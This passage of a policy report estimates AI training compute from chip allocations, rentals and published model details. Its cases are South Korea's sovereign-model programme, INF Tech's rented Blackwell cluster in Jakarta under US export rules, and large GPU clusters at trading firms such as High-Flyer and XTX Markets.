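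Motif 3 is much smaller, with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active. It would need 126 trillion training tokens to reach even the European threshold. At a more ordinary 20 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Motif 3, the top scorer on the index, may therefore have used less compute than A.X K1, a model from the previous round.

The training compute for LG's model is harder to count because the company built it by reusing the trained parameters of a smaller, earlier model. 정 (2026), who studied the technical material that all four teams had posted on Hugging Face, calls this "upcycling" in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*. Upcycling saves the developer compute, but the Commission's rules would also count the compute used in the earlier run.

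### What the state's chip allocations reveal

The ministry announced the number and model of chips it would give the teams, and for how long. These are all the inputs to the hardware formula except utilisation, so an outsider could calculate an upper limit on a run's compute before the model existed. By contrast, the crucial token count for Meituan's model became public only on the day of release.

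For the second half of 2026, the ministry promised the three remaining teams "about 1,000" Nvidia B200s, up from 768 in the first half. Many reports don't make clear whether the teams have to share them, but the price shows that they don't. An official valued the chips at about 40 billion won per team for a six-month rental (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). For 1,000 chips per team, that is about $6.80 per chip-hour, which is expensive but believable. If the teams shared 1,000 chips, it would be about $20.

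The next table shows how much compute each allocation could provide at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. For the Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer chip, the estimates use the B200's speed, which understates the total.

| Allocation | Period | Maximum compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 B200s for one team | First half of 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 B200s for one team | Second half of 2026 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
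| 1,000 B200s for one finalist | All of 2027 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 Vera Rubins for the planned frontier programme | Any six months | 1.4 × 10^26 |

Real runs are likely to be far smaller than these upper limits, because teams also need the chips for experiments, fine-tuning and failed attempts. Training Motif 3 on 20 trillion tokens would have used about a seventh of the computation that 768 chips could do in six months.

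The limits also apply only to chips from the state. SK Telecom initially rented chips to the project rather than receiving them, and became eligible for support only in the second half of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. It planned to use its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s. The state's allocations are therefore least informative about SK Telecom's model, the largest Korean one.

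Chip purchases are a less specific clue. The OECD's database of AI policies records that the ministry set aside 1.46 trillion won in 2025 to buy 13,000 advanced chips through Korean cloud companies. This shows the country's computing capacity but not which developer will use it, since the chips are also meant for research and other national projects.

### Korean models and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and none of the project's models is close to it. On the assumptions above, A.X K2 would need about 380 trillion training tokens to reach it. A finalist that used all its 1,000 chips for a single run throughout 2027, with faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would reach only 7 × 10^25 operations.

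Reusing old parameters could bring a model closer to the threshold, because the decree counts cumulative compute. A team that spent every hour of its state chips from January 2026 to December 2027 on successive versions of the same model, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would use about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. No team will work that way, but LG's upcycling shows why it matters that the decree counts compute cumulatively.

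Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025, when the draft decree appeared, that the ministry took its compute threshold from a US national security memorandum. The ministry also said that no model in South Korea or abroad yet met the standard. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, which was released seven months earlier and is well above the threshold. The ministry may have meant the whole legal test, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says a model must meet the criteria on technology and risk as well as the compute threshold.

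An operator that meets all of these conditions may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, as Cooley explains. Korean developers below the threshold still have some duties that don't depend on training compute. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists transparency rules for generative AI and separate rules for "high-impact" uses.

The government's next project could produce the first Korean model above the threshold. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier programme, and companies must match the money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The budget includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. That is about three and a half times as much per chip as in the 2025 purchase, so it may also cover buildings and power. Even if the chips were only as fast as B200s,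 they would perform 10^26 operations in just over four months.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister responsible, conceded that 1,000 chips per company are too few to keep up with the frontier. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and set the best Chinese open models as the goal (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Training LongCat-2.0 took only about a tenth of the compute set as the Korean threshold, so the programme could come close to that goal without triggering the Act's safety duties.

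The existing competition continues alongside the frontier programme. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG are in the third evaluation, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The finalists can join the frontier programme or adapt their models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the older project will still have a purpose once a frontier model exists, because companies and public bodies would choose the better model.

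The ministry planned to invite bids for the frontier programme as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose the recipients around February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The same ministry administers the AI Basic Act. It would have little need for a cloud provider or whistleblower to report a large run on chips that the government had paid for, but it would be supervising a developer partly owned by the state.

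## INF Tech in Jakarta: tracing rented chips through cloud and sales records

Unlike South Korea's science ministry, private companies that rent chips abroad rarely announce how many they will use. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, was renting about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The United States did not allow Nvidia to sell those chips to China.

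### From Silicon Valley to Jakarta

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian phone carrier, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a summary of the Journal's investigation. That is about $43,000 per chip, including the server hardware. By October 2025 the racks were running at Indosat's site in Jakarta.

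The Journal's sources said that Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, and that Indosat went ahead with the purchase after INF Tech signed a contract. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract.

Export lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was legal. The chips stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them over a network, so nobody exported them to China. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were also not on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Another retelling, PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, mistakenly has the servers arriving on "Chinese shores", which obscures why the lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

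Aivres is the most awkward link in the chain. PC Gamer reports that a third of its parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government put on the Entity List in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. As an American company, Aivres could still trade in Nvidia's chips if it followed US export rules. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-written summary of later press reports, adds little because it mentions federal investigations without naming an agency or charge.

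Aivres did not answer the Journal's questions. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers go through the same regulation, whether American or Chinese.

### What each party could see

The companies in the chain had different pieces of the information a regulator would want. The table lists what each would normally know, inferred from its role in the deal.

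| Party | Owner of the chips | Location | Tenant | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Knew its own buyer, Aivres; probably Indosat | Probably | Not necessarily | No |
| Aivres | Yes | Yes | Yes, it found INF Tech | Only what INF Tech chose to tell it |
| Indosat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hours and power used, but not the model |
| INF Tech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US government | Only if it asked | Only if it asked | Only if it asked | No |

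Indosat could probably tell a long training run from a service that answers users' questions, because training keeps the chips steadily busy, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But it would not learn how many parameters the model had or how many tokens it was trained on, which only INF Tech was certain to know.

No law required any of these companies to disclose the full chain from sale to tenant to a public body. The sale to Indosat needed no American licence, so no one had to file an application that could have shown the Commerce Department who the tenant was. Indonesian customs would have seen servers arriving for a phone company. The full chain became public only because people who knew parts of it talked to reporters.

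### What 2,304 chips could train

The hardware formula gives an upper limit on how much computation INF Tech could do with the cluster. At the B200's peak speed, the chips together could perform 5.2 × 10^18 operations per second. The table shows how long they would take to reach the three main legal thresholds.

| Training compute | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
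| 10^23 FLOP | 18 hours | 13 hours | 11 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 74 days | 56 days | 45 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |

A little-known startup with a single rental contract could therefore match Meituan's LongCat-2.0 run in about two months. In practice, it could not reach the American state thresholds, because that would take more than a year and few developers would spend that long on one run.

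None of this is evidence that INF Tech trained a model of that size. The Journal's sources said the chips were for training models for financial applications and scientific research, and such models can be quite small. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the cluster could complete one run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or 160 runs of 10^23 FLOP each. INF Tech could also fine-tune another developer's open-weight model, or train nothing and use the chips to serve customers. The published accounts of the deal give no model name, parameter count or number of tokens, so the operation-counting formula can't be applied.

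The upper limit also applies only to the 2,304-chip cluster, not to INF Tech as a whole, which could rent more chips elsewhere. If it split one training run between two cloud providers, each would see only part of the run.

Hardware evidence does have a timing advantage. At 40% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP run that started on 1 October would have lasted until late November, so the Journal reported on the cluster at about the earliest date such a run could have ended.

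### Larger tenants and larger landlords

US investigators are now examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose business is far larger than INF Tech's cluster. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. These companies are renting chips abroad, as INF Tech did. The US government also suspects Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which would break export law.

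Estimates of Megaspeed's size differ. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A headline carried by The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts related chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. At the Jakarta price per chip, $12 billion would buy roughly 280,000 chips, or 120 clusters the size of INF Tech's, and $7 billion would buy roughly 160,000 chips, or 70 clusters. The two dollar figures may well measure different things, and Megaspeed probably paid different prices for different chips.

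The investigation has been slow even though officials can demand sales records. Tang reports that, by the government's account, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and American agents visited its sites with Singapore's police. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore said it had looked into possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia, and Malaysia was investigating whether chips had then gone elsewhere.

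Malaysia had faced a similar case earlier. In June 2025 its trade ministry said it was checking a Journal report that Chinese engineers had travelled there to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to Fortune (2025). The engineers reportedly planned to take the models back to China. If the report was right, the Malaysian government learned of model training in its own country from a newspaper.

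Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad instead of renting them. Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, reported that a gap in American rules may have let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies buy Nvidia's best chips for about a year. A single unnamed industry source estimated that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in that time. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for 43 clusters like the one in Jakarta.

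In August 2026 Indosat launched a venture, Zankore by Indosat, with a target of one gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026), which printed text supplied by the company. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, compared with about 5,200 for INF Tech's chips. If Indosat comes close to its target, its tenants will be able to train much larger models than INF Tech could have trained in 2025.

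### Could a public dataset have found the cluster?

The Jakarta machines were probably large enough for the broadest public study of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used web searches, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and Epoch AI's model database to collect data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it began operating.

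The leading system on Pilz and colleagues' list in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with a peak of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, and the performance of leading systems had been growing 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the INF Tech cluster had about 1.5% of the leader's performance in October 2025, enough to qualify for the list. But the researchers looked for each system's chips, starting date, performance, owner and location, so an entry for Jakarta would have pointed to the owner, an Indonesian phone company. Pilz and colleagues warn that a system's location does not show who uses it, since many owners rent their machines out through the cloud.

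A cluster of this kind could also easily be missing. The researchers estimate that they found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the share varies greatly by chip and by company:

| Group | Estimated share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 chips | 8–16% |
| Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | Under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | About 2% |
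| Meta's chips | 43% |
| Microsoft's chips | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud business | 10% |

Owners have several reasons not to disclose their clusters. Some want competitors to remain unsure of their capacity, while the biggest cloud companies gain little from publicising anything but their largest systems. Pilz and colleagues think Chinese owners may also want to avoid attention from American regulators. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. Pilz and colleagues also say their searches were more likely to miss announcements in languages other than English and Chinese, which is a particular problem for finding clusters in Indonesia.

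They tested the link between clusters and models by trying to match their systems to the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database. They found a likely cluster for about half of the runs, but only a third of the runs had official confirmation that the developer used that cluster. These runs attracted the most public interest, so the success rate is presumably lower for obscure developers.

Epoch AI now also tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, which give their location, power capacity and construction dates. This method suits giant sites with new buildings and power lines. INF Tech's 32 racks have less than 1% of the computing power of New Carlisle and could fit in an existing hall, where satellite images would show no change.

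Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including phone carriers, oil companies, trading firms and almost all Chinese developers, owned the remaining 29%. The five companies also rent out much of their capacity, so their share of ownership doesn't show how much of the world's AI training they do. Epoch AI's separate dataset on who uses chips covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor, the labs outsiders already know most about.

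### Estimates of diverted chips

Estimates of chips that reached China illegally are even harder to connect to a particular model. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. This figure should not be added to Freifeld's figure of hundreds of thousands, which counts chips exported to Chinese companies outside China when the rules may have allowed it.

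What 100,000 chips could train depends almost entirely on who has them. If they were all H100s in one cluster running at 40% utilisation, they would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days. If a hundred companies had 1,000 each, every company would need almost ten months. The same total could therefore produce dozens of models above the threshold, or none. Export officials can still use an estimate of the total to see how far China's computing power may exceed what legal sales would account for.

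### Rules that would identify the tenant

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and Commerce is not known to have issued a final rule. The proposal was suited to training runs on American clouds, such as Falcon 180B's, but would probably not have covered INF Tech, because Indosat is an Indonesian company that rents out its own machines.

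The AI diffusion rule, which President Biden's administration issued in January 2025, required licences for exports of advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers and destinations. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). President Trump's Commerce Department announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have prevented the INF Tech deal. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export controls under Biden, told the Journal, more cautiously, that it would have let the government examine the customers as well as the exporter. Officials might still have approved the deal after examining it.

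In place of the diffusion rule, Commerce published guidance in May 2025. It warned exporters and cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know that a model trained on American chips is for a company based in China and will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. It left suppliers to spot the warning signs and did not require them to report training runs. Because INF Tech says it does no military research, the warning would not have applied to it unless a supplier had reason to doubt that statement.

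Dropping the diffusion rule also created the gap that Freifeld described. On 31 May 2026 Commerce said it would require licences for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in another country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap "a HUGE problem" and thought Chinese companies had very likely bought chips at scale. Freifeld noted that the new guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. It would not have affected the Jakarta sale, because the buyer was Indonesian.

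The Commerce Department finally addressed renting in November 2026, when its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued an interim rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is, although some early coverage, including CyberScoop's, described it as covering data centres in embargoed countries. Data centres and exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

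A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

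A deal like the one in Jakarta would need a licence today simply because the chips were going to an Indonesian company. If 2,304 chips count as significant, the tenant's headquarters in Shanghai would be a second reason.

Two bills in Congress would go further than the November rule, which works by controlling shipments of chips. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to fear losing a licence, and the rule's remote-access provisions concern overseas data centres, so they do not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access itself. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require American cloud providers to report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI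 loophole* (2026).

| Measure | Would it have applied to the Jakarta deal? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer proposal, January 2024 | Probably not; Indosat is not an American provider | Not known to be final |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Yes, through a licence for the sale | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Guidance on training Chinese models, May 2025 | Only if a supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use | A warning about existing law; the November 2026 rule adds licence duties |
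| Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, May 2026 | No; the buyer was Indonesian | Announced; enforcement through licences |
| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, if Commerce used the new power | Passed by the House; not law |
| Cloud Security Act | No; Indosat is not an American provider | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Yes, for a new shipment | In force since 19 November; comments due by mid-January 2027 |

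### The dispute over renting

Supporters of these measures argue that a ban on selling chips achieves little if the same customer can rent them. A developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, described the practice as "simply renting what they can't buy". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead in AI.

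Cloud companies have objected that identity checks are costly, intrude on customers' privacy and could drive foreign customers to providers outside American control. Nvidia objects more broadly to strict controls. It told the Journal that Biden's rules had "crippled innovation, and ceded ground to foreign rivals", and it argues that the United States keeps its lead by having other countries build on American hardware.

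The INF Tech case supports the worry that customers will move elsewhere, at least if rules apply only to American clouds, since INF Tech had already found an Indonesian provider. The November rule largely avoids this problem because it applies wherever the chips are, and any cloud company that wants more of them from Nvidia must comply. Chinese customers can still use Huawei chips in China, as China Telecom has done, and American officials would know even less about training runs there. The objection about cost is weaker for a rule limited to customers who use a significant amount of compute, although cloud companies must still check ownership to find out which customers the rule covers.

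Enforcement may also depend on trade diplomacy. Tang reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested the delay may have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

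The licence requirement for data centres exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. This exemption will be particularly hard to police because large Chinese internet companies run such systems and also train language models, and can use the same chips for both. To tell whether the exemption applied, a company renting out chips would have to know what its customer was computing. In Jakarta, only the customer, INF Tech, was certain to know that.

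The rule is limited as a way to find large training runs in general, mainly because it depends on the customer's nationality and sets no threshold for training compute. A Korean or Saudi developer could rent the same chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP without triggering the remote-access provisions. American export law also keeps licence applications confidential, so European regulators and the researchers who maintain public databases will not automatically receive the tenants' names that Commerce collects.

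## High-Flyer and XTX Markets: trading firms with large clusters

Rules on renting chips do not apply to a company that owns its machines and uses them only for itself. Several trading firms are in this position, running large clusters to predict prices. DeepSeek grew out of one of them, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, set it up in 2023. When DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

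High-Flyer's path from trading to language models is easy to trace in hindsight, but it is less clear whether anyone could have identified the firm beforehand or whether other trading firms might follow it.

### What was public before January 2025

| Date | Disclosure | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang's interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr | High-Flyer had about 10,000 chips and planned to work on general AI |
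| May 2024 | DeepSeek's report on its V2 model | 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion tokens, or 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| August 2024 | A paper on the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster | Chip type, network design and measured training speeds |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek's report on its V3 model | Active parameters, tokens, chips and chip-hours |

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful of these for estimating capacity. It describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that the team built in 2021, when many popular models had fewer than a billion parameters. They bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, which gave them about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own DGX machines at half the cost. They left room for NVLink bridges, which are fast links between pairs of chips, and added them once large language models arrived.

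In one speed test, 512 of the chips trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 8.4 million tokens every 9.7 seconds. By the usual formula, each chip performed about 132 trillion operations per second, or 42% of its peak. At that rate, all 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 88 days. A real run would have taken longer because the cluster has two halves with few links between them, and speed per chip fell as the engineers used more chips. Still, anyone who read the paper in August 2024 could have calculated that this developer had enough hardware for a run near the European threshold.

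The paper names DeepSeek-AI as its authors' employer and lists Liang alphabetically among them. A reader had to know who Liang was to connect the cluster with a hedge fund.

### DeepSeek-V3's compute by two methods

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has the inputs for both of the direct methods, which is rare for any developer. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

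6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for this run instead of the A100 cluster. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. At 30–50% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak, the hardware method gives between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The operation count falls within that range and implies a utilisation of 35%.

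The comparison also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory doubles the speed. An outsider who knew this and used the chips' peak 8-bit speed would have estimated 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is almost three times the operation count and close to the European threshold.

The actual gain was smaller for several reasons. DeepSeek kept attention and other sensitive steps in higher precision. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely for training, so the engineers had it regularly move partial sums to more accurate circuits. The chips also had to send each other a lot of data. For V3, the operation count is clearly the better estimate.

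DeepSeek still used its chips much more efficiently to train V3 than V2. It reported 172,800 H800-hours per trillion tokens for V2 and 180,000 for V3, although V3 has 76% more active parameters. Each chip therefore did about 1.7 times as much counted computation per hour for V3.

V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold, and the model would have had to train on 45 trillion tokens to reach it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used more than eleven times as much compute as V3. DeepSeek would have been well down a list of developers ranked by their largest training run.

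### Why the firm was still a surprise

DeepSeek had published most of the evidence about the cluster and the training runs, in English, and a few people had noticed. Chinese competitors cut their prices in May 2024 after DeepSeek offered V2 very cheaply. In November 2024, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a translated interview with Liang that presented DeepSeek as a leader in Chinese AI.

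Even R1's existence was public before its release. The V3 report, which came out about four weeks earlier, explains that DeepSeek had used a model from its "R1 series" to teach V3 to reason.

Outsiders lacked a good reason to treat these facts as important. Compute records could show that DeepSeek was a serious developer, but not how good its models would be for their size. When Epoch AI later estimated V2's compute from its benchmark scores, the result was 4.6 times too high. Outsiders were mostly surprised by DeepSeek's efficiency, which a list of clusters does not measure. They also had no complete count of the chips DeepSeek had acquired since 2021, so they could not tell how many experiments it could run.

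A watch list made in 2024 would also have included many firms that never trained a well-known model, so a large cluster at a hedge fund was weak evidence by itself. High-Flyer stood out because its founder had announced an interest in general AI, its engineers had altered the hardware for language models, and its researchers were publishing such models. Those signs are probably more useful than the chip count for finding the next case.

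### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the surprise over DeepSeek in January 2025 was about cost. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it calculated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million, further training on longer passages for $238,000, and final fine-tuning for $10,000.

That is an ordinary price for a run of this size. An H100 cluster at 40% utilisation and the same hourly rate would perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations for about $4.6 million. DeepSeek's model was remarkably capable for that much compute.

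The figure covers only the rental price of the official run, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. An and colleagues note that renting a cluster for about two years can cost as much as buying it. By that rule of thumb, 2,048 chips that rent for $2 an hour each would cost $72 million to buy, thirteen times the reported cost of the run.

Experiments could also easily have cost more than the final run. The same chips provide 17.9 million chip-hours in a year, and training V3 used 16% of them. If DeepSeek spent the rest on research and failed attempts, that work would have cost $30 million at the same rate, not counting salaries or time on the A100s. Another developer could repeat the published recipe for about $5.6 million, but that figure excludes the cost of developing it.

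### XTX Markets' cluster in Finland

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, now has a larger cluster than the one High-Flyer built. In a press release dated 22 January 2025, XTX Markets (2025) reported having "over 25,000 GPUs". With just over 250 employees, the firm had about 100 GPUs per employee. It also announced a data-centre project in Kajaani, Finland, costing over €1 billion, because its computing needs had "outgrown available leasing options".

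XTX has repeated the same count of "over 25,000" chips ever since. Job adverts from mid-2026 still used it, according to BeBeez. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, which compared trading firms' own statements in October, found the same figure in XTX's public material. XTX's figure for 2024 had been 20,000. "Over 25,000" is therefore a minimum that may be well out of date. XTX has not published the chip models, and the cluster's computing power could differ several-fold depending on which they are.

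A lawsuit has revealed more about XTX's newest chips than the company's announcements have. In June 2026 XTX's Finnish subsidiary sued Dell over a price increase on 1,680 servers. The two sides had agreed on a price of about $549 million, and XTX had paid roughly $5 million extra to lock it in, according to 第一财经's *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* (2026). Dell then asked for another $62–70 million because components had become more expensive. XTX put $70 million in escrow so that deliveries could continue.

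An Irish judge admitted the case to the fast-track Commercial Court with both sides' consent (Irish Examiner, *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers*). The case is in Ireland because Dell is registered there, according to Torro (2026) in the Finnish newspaper Kaleva. The hearing is due this month.

第一财经 describes the servers as carrying Nvidia GPUs but does not give the number in each. Eight per server is a common arrangement and fits the price. The order would then contain 13,440 chips at about $41,000 each, close to the $43,000 per Blackwell chip that Indosat paid for the Jakarta cluster. At four per server, the price per chip would be an implausible $82,000.

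The power figures are also consistent with this. The first Kajaani building supplies 22.5 megawatts to its computers, or 13.4 kilowatts for each of the 1,680 servers. Nvidia gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for its own eight-B200 server. The order alone would therefore nearly fill the building, so XTX may have to put some of the new servers, or its older machines, somewhere else.

The data centre began operating in November, and ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026) reports that XTX plans to open a second in 2027 and a third in 2028. XTX has invested over €400 million so far, mostly with Finnish companies, so that figure probably excludes the Dell order. The builder's contract for the first site was worth about €100 million, according to Castrén & Snellman's *YIT Data centre construction agreements with XTX Markets*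 (2025), a notice from the builder's law firm. Neither figure indicates how many chips XTX owns.

The whole campus could reach 250 megawatts, according to Datacenter Dynamics' *XTX Markets to build data center campus in Kajaani Finland*. Five buildings like the first would use only 112.5 megawatts, so later ones would have to be much larger. XTX has complained that Finnish permits for the land it needs for power lines now take years instead of months. Slow permits help people tracking large clusters, because they create public records long before any chips arrive.

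### Other trading firms

Jane Street, an American trading firm, is spending even more. McMurray puts its deals with two cloud companies, CoreWeave and Crusoe, at a combined $19 billion. The Crusoe contract is worth about $13 billion over five years. If all $13 billion went on renting chips, it would pay for about 74,000 running constantly for those five years at $4 an hour each, or 44,000 at the $6.80 an hour that South Korea's government is paying for B200s.

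Jane Street also wants its own data centres, with another 100 to 200 megawatts, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, which cites Bloomberg. Ron Minsky, who helps run the firm's technology, said it had tens of thousands of GPUs and expected to have hundreds of thousands soon. The firm's trading revenue reached $39.6 billion in 2025, so it can pay for this without outside investors.

Other firms disclose less. Hudson River Trading describes its clusters as "larger than most national labs", and Susquehanna and Jump Trading each mention thousands of chips. Citadel Securities rents Google's AI chips. Wintermute, a cryptocurrency trading firm, plans to put $1 billion into high-frequency trading and AI data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Wintermute Eyes $1 Billion AI Investment in Shift From Crypto* (2026).

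The next table shows how long some of these clusters would need to reach two legal thresholds at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip models are assumptions, except for High-Flyer's.

| Cluster | Assumed chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer, 2021 | 10,000 A100s | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| XTX, stated total | 25,000 A100s | 37 days | 1 year |
| XTX, stated total | 25,000 H100s | 12 days | 117 days |
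| XTX, Dell order | 13,440 B200s | 10 days | 96 days |
| Jane Street, "tens of thousands" | 20,000 H100s | 15 days | 146 days |
| Quadrature, stated total | 2,000 H100s | 146 days | 4 years |

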